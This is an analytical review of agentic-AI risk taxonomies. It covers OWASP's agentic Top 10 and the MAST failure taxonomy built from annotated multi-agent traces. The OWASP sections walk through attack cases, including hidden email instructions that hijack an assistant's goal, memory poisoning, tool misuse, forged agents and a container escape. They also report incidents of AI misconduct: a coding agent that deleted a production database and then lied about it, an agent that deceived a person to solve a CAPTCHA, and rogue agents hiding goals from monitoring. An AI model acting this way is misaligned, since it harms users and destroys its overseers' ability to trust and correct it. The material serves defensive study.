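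For the email assistant, least privilege would mean that the writer agent can access the mailbox but not the payroll. Least agency might also mean that it can reply only to the sender of the original email. The memory-poisoning attack would then fail at its last step, even with the malicious instruction still in memory, because the writer agent could not send a copy to the attacker.

This kind of limit works whether or not there is an attacker. The personnel agent in Microsoft's scenario fired an employee after a manager asked for advice, which it could not have done if its developers had let it make only suggestions. But limits can also block useful actions. An email assistant that can't add recipients can't copy in a colleague who needs to know, and developers have to judge for themselves how little autonomy is enough.

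### Goals, tools and code

Sotiropoulos gives a definition and an example for each of the ten entries. The definitions come from the release candidate, which is a late draft. Some names vary between OWASP's documents. For example, ASI01 is sometimes called "behavior hijack" instead of "goal hijack".

In agent goal hijack (ASI01), an attacker changes an agent's goal through text the agent reads. For example, an attacker could send a company an email with a hidden instruction to reply with the full conversation and all earlier attachments. When an employee later asks an assistant to summarise the thread, the assistant follows the instruction and sends out the material, even if the employee never clicks on anything suspicious. The main defences are to filter incoming text for instructions and to sign the agent's goals cryptographically so that changes can be detected.

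Tool misuse and exploitation (ASI02) means an agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way. In one example, an agent has a tool that accepts requests such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker words an input so that the agent treats valid records as old. The agent deletes them, then emails the summary and the data to an outsider. It had permission for each action, so checking permissions alone would not reveal the problem. Developers should tightly limit what each tool can do and require approval for individual actions.

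Unexpected code execution (ASI05) occurs when a crafted prompt or poisoned input makes an agent write or run unsafe code. Sotiropoulos describes an agent that visits a web page during a routine task and finds a request to download and run a script "to continue testing". The agent runs it inside a container meant to isolate programs from the rest of the machine, but a configuration error lets the code escape. For the matching threat in its catalogue, OWASP recommends running generated code in a sandbox, restricting which agents can generate code, and having a person review any code that would run with elevated privileges.

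### Credentials and outside components

Agents often act with someone else's credentials. Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) covers attacks that exploit the authority an agent inherits or receives from another agent. In Sotiropoulos's example, a coding assistant holds a powerful access token for a company's code repositories. While handing over a task, it accidentally passes the token to a coordinating agent that should have had few privileges. An attacker then asks the coordinating agent to make a private repository public, which the token allows it to do.

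Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a program that has more authority than the person giving it orders and uses that authority on the person's behalf. Although the leak was accidental, it took an attacker to cause harm. Tokens that work for only one task would prevent this, since the second agent could not use them. The system should also recheck authorisation as the work proceeds.

The agentic supply chain (ASI04) includes the tools, prompts, models and other agents that an agent loads at runtime. Developers of ordinary software can inspect its components before release, but an agent may connect to a new tool afterwards. For example, an attacker could tamper with the metadata of a tool that lists code repositories, so that its output suggests further actions. The agent would then treat the suggestions as part of its workflow and carry them out with its own credentials. Sotiropoulos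 advises developers to accept only signed components, pin their versions, and run third-party tools in a sandbox.

### Memory, messages and trust

Memory and context poisoning (ASI06) covers more than the attack on the email assistant. It includes false information as well as hidden instructions, and it can affect short-term context as well as stored memory. In one scenario in OWASP's catalogue, an attacker keeps repeating a false pricing rule to an AI travel agent until it records chartered flights as free. OWASP recommends validating information before storing it and keeping the memories of different users and tasks apart.

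Sotiropoulos expects this risk to grow because companies increasingly adapt agents by adding to their memory instead of retraining the model. Developers control retraining, but an agent can add to its memory at any time, including while it reads a stranger's email.

Insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07) concerns messages that an attacker can forge, change or replay because the agents don't check who sent them. An attacker might register a fake agent with a copied description of a real one. Other agents would then accept it and send it instructions, which the attacker could read or alter. The largely conventional remedy is for agents to sign their messages and prove their identity to each other. This wouldn't help if an attacker had taken over a genuine agent, because its signature would still be valid.

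In human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09), an attacker takes advantage of a user's trust in an agent, for instance through emotional manipulation or a convincing but false explanation. In Sotiropoulos's example, an assistant tells a finance worker that a payment is safe because it has checked the company's policy. The check relied on a poisoned memory, and the worker approves a fraudulent payment.

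A human approval step does little to stop this attack, which works by getting a person's approval. In its catalogue, OWASP suggests limiting the agent's ability to show links and having another model check its replies for manipulation. The definition of ASI09 mentions only attackers, so it would not clearly cover a case where the assistant made a mistake about the policy and the worker believed it, even though the company might have lost the same amount.

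These entries overlap a good deal. The poisoned email assistant fits ASI06 because of the stored instruction, ASI01 because it works towards the attacker's goal, and ASI02 because it misuses its email tool. The overlap does little harm to developers using the list as a checklist, since it gives them three chances to notice the problem. It matters more to anyone counting incidents by category.

OWASP's documents classify one such case in two different ways. An attacker inserted a destructive prompt into the code of Amazon Q, a coding assistant, and Amazon unknowingly published it in an update. The prompt did not work as intended. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite the case as an example of tool misuse, while OWASP's catalogue, updated at the same time to match the Top 10, lists it under supply chain attacks.

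### Cascading failures

Sotiropoulos defines cascading failures (ASI08) as cases where "a single fault or malicious event" spreads across linked agents, whose automatic actions make the harm worse. The definition includes faults, so it covers failures that no attacker caused.

His example is a group of agents that defends a computer network. One agent mistakes harmless traffic for the start of a coordinated attack. The others accept the alert without checking it and begin shutting down services and cutting off parts of the network. The company suffers the same outage whether the first agent hallucinated the attack or someone planted a false alert.

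Companies that have restated the entry for their customers also leave open how the fault starts. Snyk's *Cascading Failures* distinguishes ASI08 by the way a fault spreads. SecureFlag's *Cascading Failures Vulnerability in LLM* lists hallucination, malicious input, a corrupted tool, poisoned memory and a spoofed message as possible starting points. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08* gives the clearest accidental case, in which a planning agent hallucinates unsafe steps and a second agent carries them out automatically.

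This is worse with agents than in a chain of human workers because agents delegate and act without a person approving each step. They also save their results, so an error can keep influencing new plans after its source is gone.

The catalogue had a narrower version of this idea, "cascading hallucination attacks" (T5). All four scenarios in the detailed entry begin with an attacker planting false information. But the catalogue's introduction describes an accidental case, in which one agent misreads a suspicious financial transaction as legitimate and others act on its judgment. ASI08 drops the word "attacks" and includes both deliberate and accidental cases.

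The list still leaves out many accidents. If an agent working alone hallucinates a fact and acts on it, ASI08 does not apply because the failure has not cascaded, and none of the ten entries is about hallucination as such. ASI08 describes how far a failure spreads, so it nearly always applies alongside another description of what went wrong.

The defences are the same whatever the cause. Sotiropoulos recommends rate limits, and barriers between groups of agents so that one group's error can't reach the rest. For hallucinations that spread, OWASP also recommends a second check on an agent's information before anyone uses it in a critical decision. In the network example, the system could require confirmation from an independent detector before it cuts anything off. That would have prevented the false alarm but would also delay the response to a real attack.

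### Rogue agents

OWASP is less consistent about whether a rogue agent (ASI10) requires an attacker. In the short definition Sotiropoulos gives, rogue agents are "compromised or malicious" agents that depart from their intended goals, collude, copy themselves or take over workflows. Read alone, this definition means somebody must have subverted the agent or built it to do harm.

But in his longer explanation, Sotiropoulos describes an agent that becomes "misaligned or compromised" and acts independently. He lists behavioural drift as a possible cause, alongside repeated injections and compromised components. In their launch post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues don't mention an attacker for this entry. They refer to agents that showed "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action".

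Secondary accounts repeat different versions of ASI10. Auth0's summary includes only compromised agents, while TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* includes misaligned ones. A developer who relied on Auth0's summary could reasonably conclude that ASI10 doesn't cover an agent that goes wrong without being compromised.

OWASP's example supports the broader reading. A coding agent at the software company Replit invented a maintenance task and ran a command that deleted a production database. It then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion, and Replit's chief executive said that it "hid it and lied about it". The account describes no attacker, but OWASP's catalogue lists the same incident under supply chain attacks and attributes it to poor separation between test and production systems, tools without a sandbox, and unvalidated prompts.

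PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* offers a way to reconcile the definitions. In its interpretation, the entry covers what an agent does after its behaviour begins to diverge, not the intrusion that may have started the divergence. One pattern is an agent that appears compliant while pursuing a hidden objective, whether or not an attacker gave it that objective.

OWASP lists rogue agents (T13), which are malicious or compromised, separately from misaligned and deceptive behaviours (T7). In its summary of T7, OWASP writes that the agent develops a harmful strategy "without direct malicious input", but in the detailed entry it writes that the threat occurs when attackers exploit prompt injection or AI's tendency to get around constraints.

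The examples for T7 mostly involve no attacker. In one, an agent trades shares illegally on confidential information about a merger. In another, an agent falsely claims to have a vision impairment to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. OWASP says this threat is at an early stage. It distinguishes T7 from hallucination, saying that the behaviour comes from advanced reasoning and not random error.

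That distinction is hard to apply to the Replit agent, whose false answers might have been deception or further hallucinations following the first. Sotiropoulos cautions against seeing such behaviour as "a Terminator movie" and points to an OpenAI paper on how the pressure to supply an answer makes hallucination worse. It is also unclear how far an agent must stray from its purpose before it counts as rogue. An agent that misunderstands an instruction and deletes the wrong table has strayed, but few people would call it an insider threat.

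Snyk's *Rogue agents* explains that detection is difficult because each action may look reasonable even when the overall pattern is harmful. A rule that checks actions one at a time would miss the pattern. Sotiropoulos advises developers to monitor agents for drift, unexpected tool use and contact with new partners, and to investigate anomalies as they would with a suspicious employee. Developers first need to know what normal behaviour looks like, which is harder for an agent that plans each task afresh. OWASP notes that no cryptographic method yet exists to verify a language model's integrity, so it recommends controlled hosting and regular red teaming for agents that someone may have tampered with.

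### The 2026 list for language-model applications

OWASP's separate Top 10 for language-model applications provides some evidence on how often agents cause trouble. The new edition, which OWASP lists on its site under 3 August 2026, combines practitioners' votes with incident data.

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, according to Infosecurity Magazine, which reproduces OWASP's chart of the changes. The category covers applications that let a model's output lead to damaging actions. ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that the rise pushed supply chain risks down to fourth place and data and model poisoning to fifth.

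Invicti, another security company, calls this the biggest move on the list and the one where votes and incidents agree most clearly. If so, the exact weight given to the incident data hardly affected it. The weight matters much more for prompt injection, where votes and incidents diverge. They diverge in the opposite direction for misinformation. Invicti thinks the recorded incidents justify a rise of more than two places, and suspects that practitioners still judge the risk by how people used language models in the past.

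The rise of excessive agency suggests that harm from models with tools is real and not just expected by experts. It doesn't show how much of that harm involved attackers, since a model with too much freedom can do damage with or without an attacker. The excessive agency entry now refers readers to the agentic Top 10 for cases where the model acts on its own.

OWASP has not revised the agentic list in the same way, and its page still shows the December 2025 edition. The newer incident data can't easily be used to update it, because a case counted as excessive agency on the language-model list might be tool misuse, identity abuse or a rogue agent on the agentic list. Someone would have to reread the incidents to find out which.

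## MAST, a taxonomy built from annotated runs of multi-agent systems

Cemri and colleagues built MAST from complete traces, so they could look for the step where a run went wrong, whereas OWASP's incident data comes from reports of damage.

### From traces to categories

The team began with five systems that differed in purpose and organisation. ChatDev and MetaGPT simulate a software company, with agents in roles such as programmer and tester. HyperAgent fixes software bugs, and its planner agent directs a navigator, an editor and an executor. AG2 is a general toolkit for building agents, and the team used it for school mathematics problems. In the fifth system, a supervisor directs one specialist agent for each app in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps such as email and music. AppWorld comes with a single agent, so the team built the multi-agent version itself.

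The team collected more than 30 traces from each system. It mostly used benchmarks on which the systems' developers had already reported results, and it avoided tasks designed to be unusually hard.

The six annotators read the traces without a preset list of failures. They gave each failure a short label, then grouped the labels into failure modes and the modes into categories. Each annotator spent more than 20 hours reading. If they divided the traces between them, they had roughly 50 minutes per 15,000-line trace, so they probably skimmed long stretches.

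The number of categories depended partly on the team's choices. An earlier workshop version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, also covered five systems and more than 150 tasks, but its four annotators identified 18 failure modes in four categories. One of those categories, "organizational breakdowns", has no direct equivalent in MAST.

The team also removed modes that concerned only efficiency. In one AppWorld run, the supervisor wanted the first ten songs of a playlist, and the agents took ten rounds of conversation to fetch them one at a time, although a single request would have returned all ten. MAST doesn't count this as a failure. Yet the most common mode on the final list is needless repetition of steps, which by MAST's definition may cause only a delay.

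### Agreement between annotators

Cohen's kappa, the team's measure of agreement between annotators, has a simple formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the labellers would be expected to agree if each assigned labels at random, but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 0.5 means that the labellers' agreement was halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

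Three annotators independently labelled five traces with the first draft of the taxonomy, and their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.24. They then went through their disagreements and split, merged, added and removed failure modes until they agreed about all five traces. Their kappa was 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on another five.

The published figure of 0.88 matches the average of those last two rounds, so it seems to rest on ten of the exercise's 15 traces. The team was right to test each revision on fresh traces, because agreement on the old ones would have proved little. But the annotators had also written the definitions. They had spent about ten hours settling their differences, and some of what they agreed on may never have been written down. Someone working only from the definitions might well agree with them less.

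The team also tested the finished taxonomy on Magentic-One and OpenManus, two general-purpose assistants that had not been used to develop it. Kappa was 0.79 without further changes to the definitions, which is some evidence that the modes are not specific to the first five systems.

### The model annotator

The team used OpenAI's o1 to annotate the full dataset, with a prompt that contained the definitions and an example of each failure mode. o1 had an accuracy of 94% and a kappa of 0.77 when compared with the human labels.

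Agreement of 94% and a kappa of 0.77 imply that chance agreement was about 74%, since (0.94 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.77. A labeller who knew how common failures were but nothing about the traces would therefore have agreed with the humans about 74% of the time. The model improved on that by 20 percentage points out of a possible 26.

Chance agreement is this high because most modes are absent from most traces. For each trace, the annotator decides whether each of the 14 modes is present. The model found 77% of the failures that the humans had marked, and the humans had also marked 83% of the failures it reported. These rates fit the other scores if the humans answered "present" in about 16% of decisions, or roughly two modes per trace. A program that always answered "absent" would then have an accuracy of 84% and a kappa of zero without finding a single failure.

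The team's own comparison shows that accuracy can be a poor measure of how well a model finds failures. Without the examples in its prompt, o1 found only 62% of the failures, yet its accuracy was still 89%. Kappa fell much further than accuracy, from 0.77 to 0.58.

The test was also very small. According to the methods section, the team used the results of the third round, which had five traces, but in the introduction to the March 2025 version, Cemri and colleagues give the number as ten. With 14 modes to judge in each trace, that makes 70 or 140 decisions, of which perhaps 11 or 22 were failures. Some of the rarer modes may not have come up, so nobody knows how well the model recognises them.

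This matters because the published shares rest almost entirely on the model's labels. If o1 misses one failure mode more often than another, the first will look rarer than it is, and a larger dataset won't correct the error. Other models might also produce different shares. *MAESTRO* (2026), an evaluation suite unrelated to the threat-modelling method of that name, found that model judges can differ in how they label the finer categories of failure. The project's public code repository, *MAST* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), provides the human labels and the model's labels as separate files, so other researchers can at least check the overlap.

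### The 14 failure modes

The table gives the shares from two versions of the paper. The April 2025 figures come from just over 200 traces and the October figures from 1,642.

| Failure mode | What happens | April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design issues, total | | 41.77% | 44.2% |
| 1.1 Disobey task specification | The system violates a requirement or constraint of the task | 10.98% | 11.8% |
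| 1.2 Disobey role specification | An agent departs from its assigned role and may behave like another agent | 0.50% | 1.5% |
| 1.3 Step repetition | Agents needlessly redo steps they have already completed | 17.14% | 15.7% |
| 1.4 Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent exchanges and goes back to an earlier state | 3.33% | 2.8% |
| 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | Agents do not recognise that they should stop | 9.82% | 12.4% |
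| Inter-agent misalignment, total | | 36.94% | 32.3% |
| 2.1 Conversation reset | A dialogue starts again for no good reason | 2.33% | 2.2% |
| 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear or incomplete information instead of asking | 11.65% | 6.8% |
| 2.3 Task derailment | Agents drift away from the purpose of the task | 7.15% | 7.4% |
| 2.4 Information withholding | An agent has information that another agent needs and does not pass it on | 1.66% | 0.8% |
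| 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another agent has told it | 0.17% | 1.9% |
| 2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent reasons its way to one action and takes another | 13.98% | 13.2% |
| Task verification, total | | 21.30% | 23.5% |
| 3.1 Premature termination | The work ends before the agents have met the objective | 7.82% | 6.2% |
| 3.2 No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result, or the check leaves something out | 6.82% | 8.2% |
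| 3.3 Incorrect verification | A check takes place but fails to validate the result properly | 6.66% | 9.1% |

The table's percentages are shares of all the failures the annotator marked, not shares of runs. A run with three failures counts three times. Repeated steps make up 15.7% of failures, but the share of runs in which agents repeated steps could be considerably higher.

Many of the examples are simple mistakes. In an AG2 run, one agent correctly explained that a problem lacked the information needed to solve it, but the other kept repeating the instruction to continue (mode 1.5). In a HyperAgent run, an agent found that a software library was missing and replaced it with another, then went back to the missing one as if it had never made the switch (mode 1.4). Another pair of agents found the answer, that a man had spent $4,500 at a market, but went on to report how much money he had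 left (mode 2.3).

Verification failures often involve checks that are too shallow. ChatDev produced a chess program that passed every review but accepted illegal moves. This happened because the reviewing agent checked things like whether the code compiled and had comments, but not whether it followed the rules of chess. In an AG2 run, the agents treated 20 fish as a cost of $20, and none of them caught the error.

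The category names suggest causes, but the annotators could see only behaviour. Mode 1.1 is in the system design category, but Cemri and colleagues list four possible reasons for it: badly designed roles and workflow, a vague request from the user, a model that doesn't understand its instructions, and a model that understands them but doesn't follow them. Only the first is clearly a fault in the system's design. The finding that 44% of failures are system design issues therefore rests partly on an assumption about what caused them.

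The name "inter-agent misalignment" is similarly misleading. The largest mode in this category, reasoning-action mismatch, can happen to an agent working alone, and so can task derailment. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which applies MAST to failed runs, points out that several modes in the category can occur only when agents communicate. But the two modes that always require a second agent, withholding information and ignoring input, make up less than 3% of all failures. The category's 32% share therefore overstates how many failures involved agents working together badly.

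The team reports low correlations between the three categories, from 0.17 to 0.32, as evidence that they are distinct. Individual modes overlap more, with the strongest correlation, 0.63, between loss of conversation history and conversation reset, which belong to different categories. These two modes look much the same in a trace, and the team acknowledges that an automated annotator may confuse modes with similar symptoms.

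### A failed login

One AppWorld run shows that choosing a label can be hard. The supervisor agent told the phone agent to log in to the user's phone app, and gave it a password and an email address to use as the username. The phone agent looked up the app's documentation, which stated that the username was the account's phone number. It tried the email address anyway, and the app rejected the login.

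The phone agent then told the supervisor that the credentials were wrong and asked for the correct ones, but didn't mention that the app required a phone number. The supervisor had access to the user's contact details and could probably have supplied the number, but it didn't ask what was wrong with the username. The agents kept trying to log in and never completed the task.

The team classifies this as information withholding (mode 2.4), because the phone agent had read the one fact the supervisor needed. But the supervisor also failed to ask for clarification, which is mode 2.2. The phone agent's first attempt may also have been a mismatch between reasoning and action, since it used an email address immediately after reading that it needed a phone number. If so, the failure began before the agents communicated.

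The choice affects the repair. If the problem is withheld information, a developer might require agents to pass on the relevant documentation whenever a tool returns an error. Checking the username's format before sending it would be enough to fix the phone agent's own mistake. Cemri and colleagues note the same difficulty in general terms: information can be missing because one agent withheld it, another ignored it, or it was lost in a long conversation.

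### How the shares changed

In March 2025 the taxonomy was called MASFT, and its three categories accounted for 37%, 31% and 31% of failures. In the April version, Cemri and colleagues renamed it MAST, added Magentic-One and OpenManus, and put verification failures at only 21%. An intermediate version with more than 1,000 traces still called the first category "specification issues". The final version calls it "system design issues", a name that places more responsibility on the people who build the system.

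The 14 modes stayed the same between April and October, and most of their shares moved by less than three percentage points. The exception was failure to ask for clarification, which rose from 2.09% in March to 11.65% in April, then fell to 6.8% in October.

A larger sample can't fully explain the changes between March and April. The published percentages fit totals of 382 failures in March and 601 in April. If those totals are right, the number of times an agent ignored another's input fell from 18 to one, even though the sample grew by about 50 traces. Adding traces cannot remove failures from the old ones, so the team must have replaced or relabelled some traces. The broad pattern has held, with verification never the largest category, but differences of a few percentage points between individual modes are probably not worth acting on.

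The percentages are also quoted without mention of the sample they came from. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) presents a list of MAST shares as rates from its own runs, but they match the October figures to the decimal.

### Comparing systems and models

In the April version, AG2 solved 59% of its problems, MetaGPT 40%, Magentic-One 38%, ChatDev 33%, HyperAgent 25% and the AppWorld system 13%. These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because most of them worked on different benchmarks. ChatDev and MetaGPT did share a set of programming tasks, but even that comparison is unreliable, because in March the team had reported 25% for ChatDev and 66% for MetaGPT.

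The systems also failed in different ways. The AppWorld system often stopped too early, OpenManus tended to repeat steps, and HyperAgent had trouble with both repetition and incorrect verification. ChatDev and MetaGPT, which assign agents to check work, generally had fewer failures than systems without such agents. A developer with a profile like this for their own system can use it to decide what to fix first.

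The final version also compares models, including GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, on programming, mathematics and general tasks. The systems' common structure limits how far the results apply. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) observes that the agents in each system share an orchestrator and a workspace, and that failure modes such as conversation reset do not arise when each agent keeps its own context.

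### Attempts to repair ChatDev and AG2

To test whether simple changes would remove the failures, the team modified two of the systems without changing the underlying model. In ChatDev, the agent playing the chief product officer had ended discussions with the chief executive before they had covered all the requirements. The team first rewrote the role descriptions so that only the senior agent could end a conversation, and told the reviewing agents to look for edge cases specific to the task.

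The second change had the agents repeat ChatDev's cycle of design, coding and testing, which they normally go through once. They stopped when the chief technology officer agent confirmed that they had dealt with every review comment, or when they reached a fixed limit on the number of cycles.

The team tried both versions on 32 programming tasks, such as writing a chess game or a body-mass calculator. The original ChatDev succeeded on 25.0%, the version with new role descriptions on 34.4%, and the version with the new cycle on 40.6%. The reported gains of 9.4% and 15.6% are percentage points over the original system, or three and five more working programs.

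A gain of five programs would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in a standard two-sided test, even if the new version had succeeded on everything the old one got right. On HumanEval, a common test of short programming problems, the same changes raised the success rate only from 89.6% to 90.3% and 91.5%, though there was little room for improvement.

The AG2 experiment is stronger because it used 200 mathematics problems and six repetitions. The original system had two agents, a student and an assistant that could run code. One modification gave them a clearer prompt with a section on checking the answer. The other replaced them with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation.

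| AG2 configuration | Accuracy with GPT-4 | Accuracy with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| New prompt | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| New arrangement of agents | 85.50% | 88.83% |

The new prompt helped with both models. The new arrangement helped with GPT-4o, but its effect with GPT-4 was too small to distinguish from chance. A redesign that works with one model may therefore have little effect with another.

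Cemri and colleagues also ran the model annotator on the systems before and after these changes. It marked fewer failures in the modified versions, and the team concluded that, for both systems, rearranging the agents worked better than rewriting prompts. For AG2, this conflicts with the accuracy results, which were clearly higher for the new prompt with GPT-4 and very slightly higher with GPT-4o. Fewer marked failures evidently don't guarantee more correct answers, so developers who use MAST to judge a repair should also check the success rate.

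### Whether better models would be enough

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not remove all these failures. They compare multi-agent systems with human organisations, citing Charles Perrow's 1984 book on accidents in high-risk technologies. Capable people can fail disastrously in a badly structured organisation, and they expect the same of capable models. If they are right, developers should put more effort into memory, verification and communication between agents instead of waiting for better models.

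The MAST paper's main evidence that at least some failures depend on a system's design is that repairs to ChatDev and AG2 improved performance while the model stayed the same. The paper also describes a run in which ChatDev was asked to write a version of Wordle, a game with a new five-letter word every day. ChatDev used a short fixed list of words. When told explicitly not to use a fixed list, it wrote one anyway and introduced new errors. The paper attributes this to how the system interprets requirements. That explanation would be more convincing if the same model, working alone, had written the game correctly.

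The repairs show that design matters, but the conjecture is about what happens when models improve. A direct test would keep the design fixed and change the model. The AG2 results include a small test of this kind, in which the original system did no better with GPT-4o than with GPT-4. But the two models were fairly close in ability, and both already solved about 84% of the problems.

Even after the repairs, the best version of ChatDev failed on 19 of 32 tasks. The team takes this as a sign that such systems need deeper structural changes, but it would also be expected if GPT-4o was not good enough at programming. Some failure modes seem more likely than others to disappear as models improve. A stronger model should be less likely to confuse the number of fish with their price, but a framework that discards part of the conversation will cause problems for any model that needs the missing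 part.

The traces and the annotator are public, so researchers could run the same frameworks on the same tasks with current models and see which of the 14 modes become rarer. They would need to count failures per run, because MAST's shares always add up to 100% and would look much the same if every kind of failure fell by half.

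## Later trace-based taxonomies and how consistently failures can be labelled

The annotators who wrote MAST's definitions agreed well with each other when applying them, but another team starting from other traces might have arrived at different categories. Later studies test this only indirectly, by building new taxonomies from other material or applying MAST to new systems.

### Failures in debates between agents

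*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies debates in which several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Typically three, five or seven agents debated for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed at the end, a moderator chose the answer. The questions came from eight datasets on subjects including finance, medicine, ethics and programming.

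Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. The researchers built their taxonomy from the 3,211 of these that went beyond the first round. A small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, summarised each run and gave it three to eight tags describing what went wrong. Software merged near-duplicate tags, and language models sorted the rest into labels, adding new labels for clusters of tags that fit no existing label. The researchers edited the labels to remove redundancy.

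They had chosen the six broad groups before the sorting began, whereas the MAST annotators started without a list. A tag that fit none of the six groups could be left unsorted, but it could not lead to a seventh group.

| Broad group | Share of failed runs | Most common label in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery or correction | 94.9% | Agents keep a wrong framing after a correction or an alternative appears |
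| Consensus or decision | 83.4% | Agents agree too early, without checking the answer |
| Coordination or orchestration | 53.0% | A moderator or supervisor chooses badly or fails to resolve a conflict |
| Tool or evidence use | 44.5% | Agents fail to find the evidence or to match it to the question |
| Reasoning or task understanding | 43.3% | An agent guesses or relies on an unsupported assumption |
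| Communication or deliberation | 14.2% | An agent contributes little or nothing |

Unlike MAST's percentages, these are shares of runs, and the average run has about four different labels. The figure for recovery is less striking than it looks, because nearly all of these runs would qualify. Every run in the set ended with a wrong answer after more than one round, and the recovery group covers any failure to repair a mistake or keep the better-supported answer.

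### How many traces are enough

Researchers who build a taxonomy from traces usually stop when new traces no longer produce new categories, a point they call saturation. Pitre and colleagues tested for saturation by drawing random samples from their labelled runs and counting how many categories appeared in each sample.

They report 6 parent, 11 child and 26 leaf categories. Samples of 50 runs contained every parent and child category, but only 80.8% of the leaves on average. That share rose to 91.9% with 200 runs and 99.2% with 2,000.

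The team names the levels inconsistently, with 11 "child" categories in the saturation test but 24 child and 11 leaf labels elsewhere in the paper. In the full list of definitions, the six groups contain 26 labels, and the three most common of these are divided into 11 narrower ones. The 11 "child" categories in the saturation test therefore appear to be these subdivisions, not a level between the groups and the 26 labels. Even the rarest of the 11 occurs in 153 runs, so it's unsurprising that small samples include them.

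The team also split a label only when it had more than 600 entries. With more runs, more labels would probably have passed that limit, so the number of categories depends partly on the amount of data.

The results for the 26 leaves mostly reflect how rare some of them are. Given the published counts, a random sample of 50 runs would be expected to contain 21 or 22 of the 26, about as many as the team found. Similarly, in MAST, a failure that occurs in 1% of runs would have a 22% chance of being absent from the 150 traces, so experts could stop finding new failures and still have missed several rare ones.

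A label can also be rare because cases that could fit it get a different label. Pitre and colleagues labelled only one of the 3,211 runs as sycophancy, which includes agreeing with the majority instead of evaluating a claim independently. But they labelled 1,053 runs as "social convergence without verification", which includes agents agreeing because others agree. Another team could easily have labelled many of those runs as sycophancy.

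Resampling can't reveal this kind of ambiguity, because every sample uses the same finished labels. The team's test with human readers is more informative. Before seeing the taxonomy, three annotators read each of 200 failed runs and described the errors in their own words. The team could match 93.4% of these errors to one of the taxonomy's fine labels and 98.1% to one of its broad groups. This is good evidence that the taxonomy covers nearly all the errors people notice in these debates. It is weaker evidence that the annotators would have drawn the same boundaries between categories, because the team did the matching and some categories are very wide.

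### The groups that other teams chose

Pitre and colleagues also summarise several earlier schemes. One is TRAIL (Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 148 traces with 841 marked errors. Lu and colleagues (2025) ran agents 204 times on 34 tasks and studied the 104 failures. Zhu and colleagues (2025) sorted errors by what the agent was doing, such as planning or using its memory.

| Scheme | Broad groups |
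|---|---|
| MAST | System design; inter-agent misalignment; task verification |
| Pitre and colleagues | Recovery; consensus; coordination; tool and evidence use; reasoning; communication |
| TRAIL | Reasoning; planning and coordination; system execution |
| Lu and colleagues | Planning; execution; response generation; tool-related errors |
| Zhu and colleagues | Planning; tool use; memory; reflection; action; system-level failures |

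Planning appears in three of the five schemes, but no two schemes have the same set of groups. Verification is a main group only in MAST. Pitre and colleagues classify agreeing without checking an answer as a consensus failure, and applying a correction without checking it as a recovery failure. Both could count as verification failures in MAST.

Some narrower categories do recur. MAST's "information withholding" is close to "poor information sharing" in the debate taxonomy, and both are rare, at 0.8% of failures in MAST and 29 of the 3,211 debates. But needless repetition of steps, the most common mode in MAST, has no label of its own in the debate taxonomy, perhaps because a five-round debate gives agents few chances to repeat steps.

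### Faults in the software around the agents

A taxonomy built from bug reports differs even more from MAST. For *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) collected 13,602 problem reports and code changes from 40 popular open-source projects for building or running agents. They used only closed reports and accepted changes, so developers had usually found the cause and fixed it. Two of the researchers then studied a random sample of 385 in detail.

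They classified each fault by type, symptom and root cause, which produced 34 types, 12 symptoms and 12 root causes. In one case, the agent framework crewAI would not install on Windows because it relied on a library that did not support Windows. The type of fault was a dependency problem, and the symptom was an installation that stopped partway. The root cause was "dependency drift", meaning that outside software no longer matched what the framework assumed.

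The largest group, with 155 faults, concerned infrastructure such as installation, compatibility and error handling. Another 86 concerned the agent's reasoning and control, 67 its context and memory, and 62 its tools and connections to other systems. The most common root cause, at 28.0%, was a mismatch in data formats, for instance when a model's loosely structured output reached a program that expected a fixed format. Dependency drift followed at 21.9%. These percentages leave out some faults, since the symptom counts add up to 352 and the root cause counts to 361.

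Most of MAST's failure modes would fall under a single symptom category in this scheme, "agent behaviour anomalies", which includes repeated steps, departures from an assigned role and lost context. This category covers 24 of the 352 symptoms (6.8%). The two taxonomies differ largely because MAST is based on traces and this scheme on bug reports. A framework that won't install produces no trace to annotate, and bad reasoning by a model may not lead to a bug report that a developer can close.

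Separating symptoms from causes also lets researchers check how well one predicts the other. Of 28 installation errors, 26 came from dependency drift, so a developer who sees this symptom can be fairly confident about the cause. Only 12 of the 24 behaviour anomalies came from the most common cause, problems in managing the agent's state. Anomalies with different causes might look similar in a trace, so annotators who have only the trace would often be guessing at the root cause.

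Shah and colleagues also asked 145 developers to rate how relevant each type of fault was to their work, and the average rating was 3.97 out of 5. In their comments, some developers wanted more attention to poor coordination between agents, answers that look valid but are wrong, and processes that get stuck waiting for human approval. The first two are much closer to what MAST covers. The survey measures whether developers recognise the categories, which is easier to achieve than getting two developers to give the same bug the same label.

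### Finding the responsible agent and step

Failure attribution locates the failure in a run rather than categorizing it. A person or model examines the trace and names the agent responsible and the decisive step, usually defined as the earliest step whose correction would have let the run succeed. Zhang and colleagues (2025) built the Who&When dataset for this task. Pitre and colleagues report that it contains 184 annotations across 127 systems.

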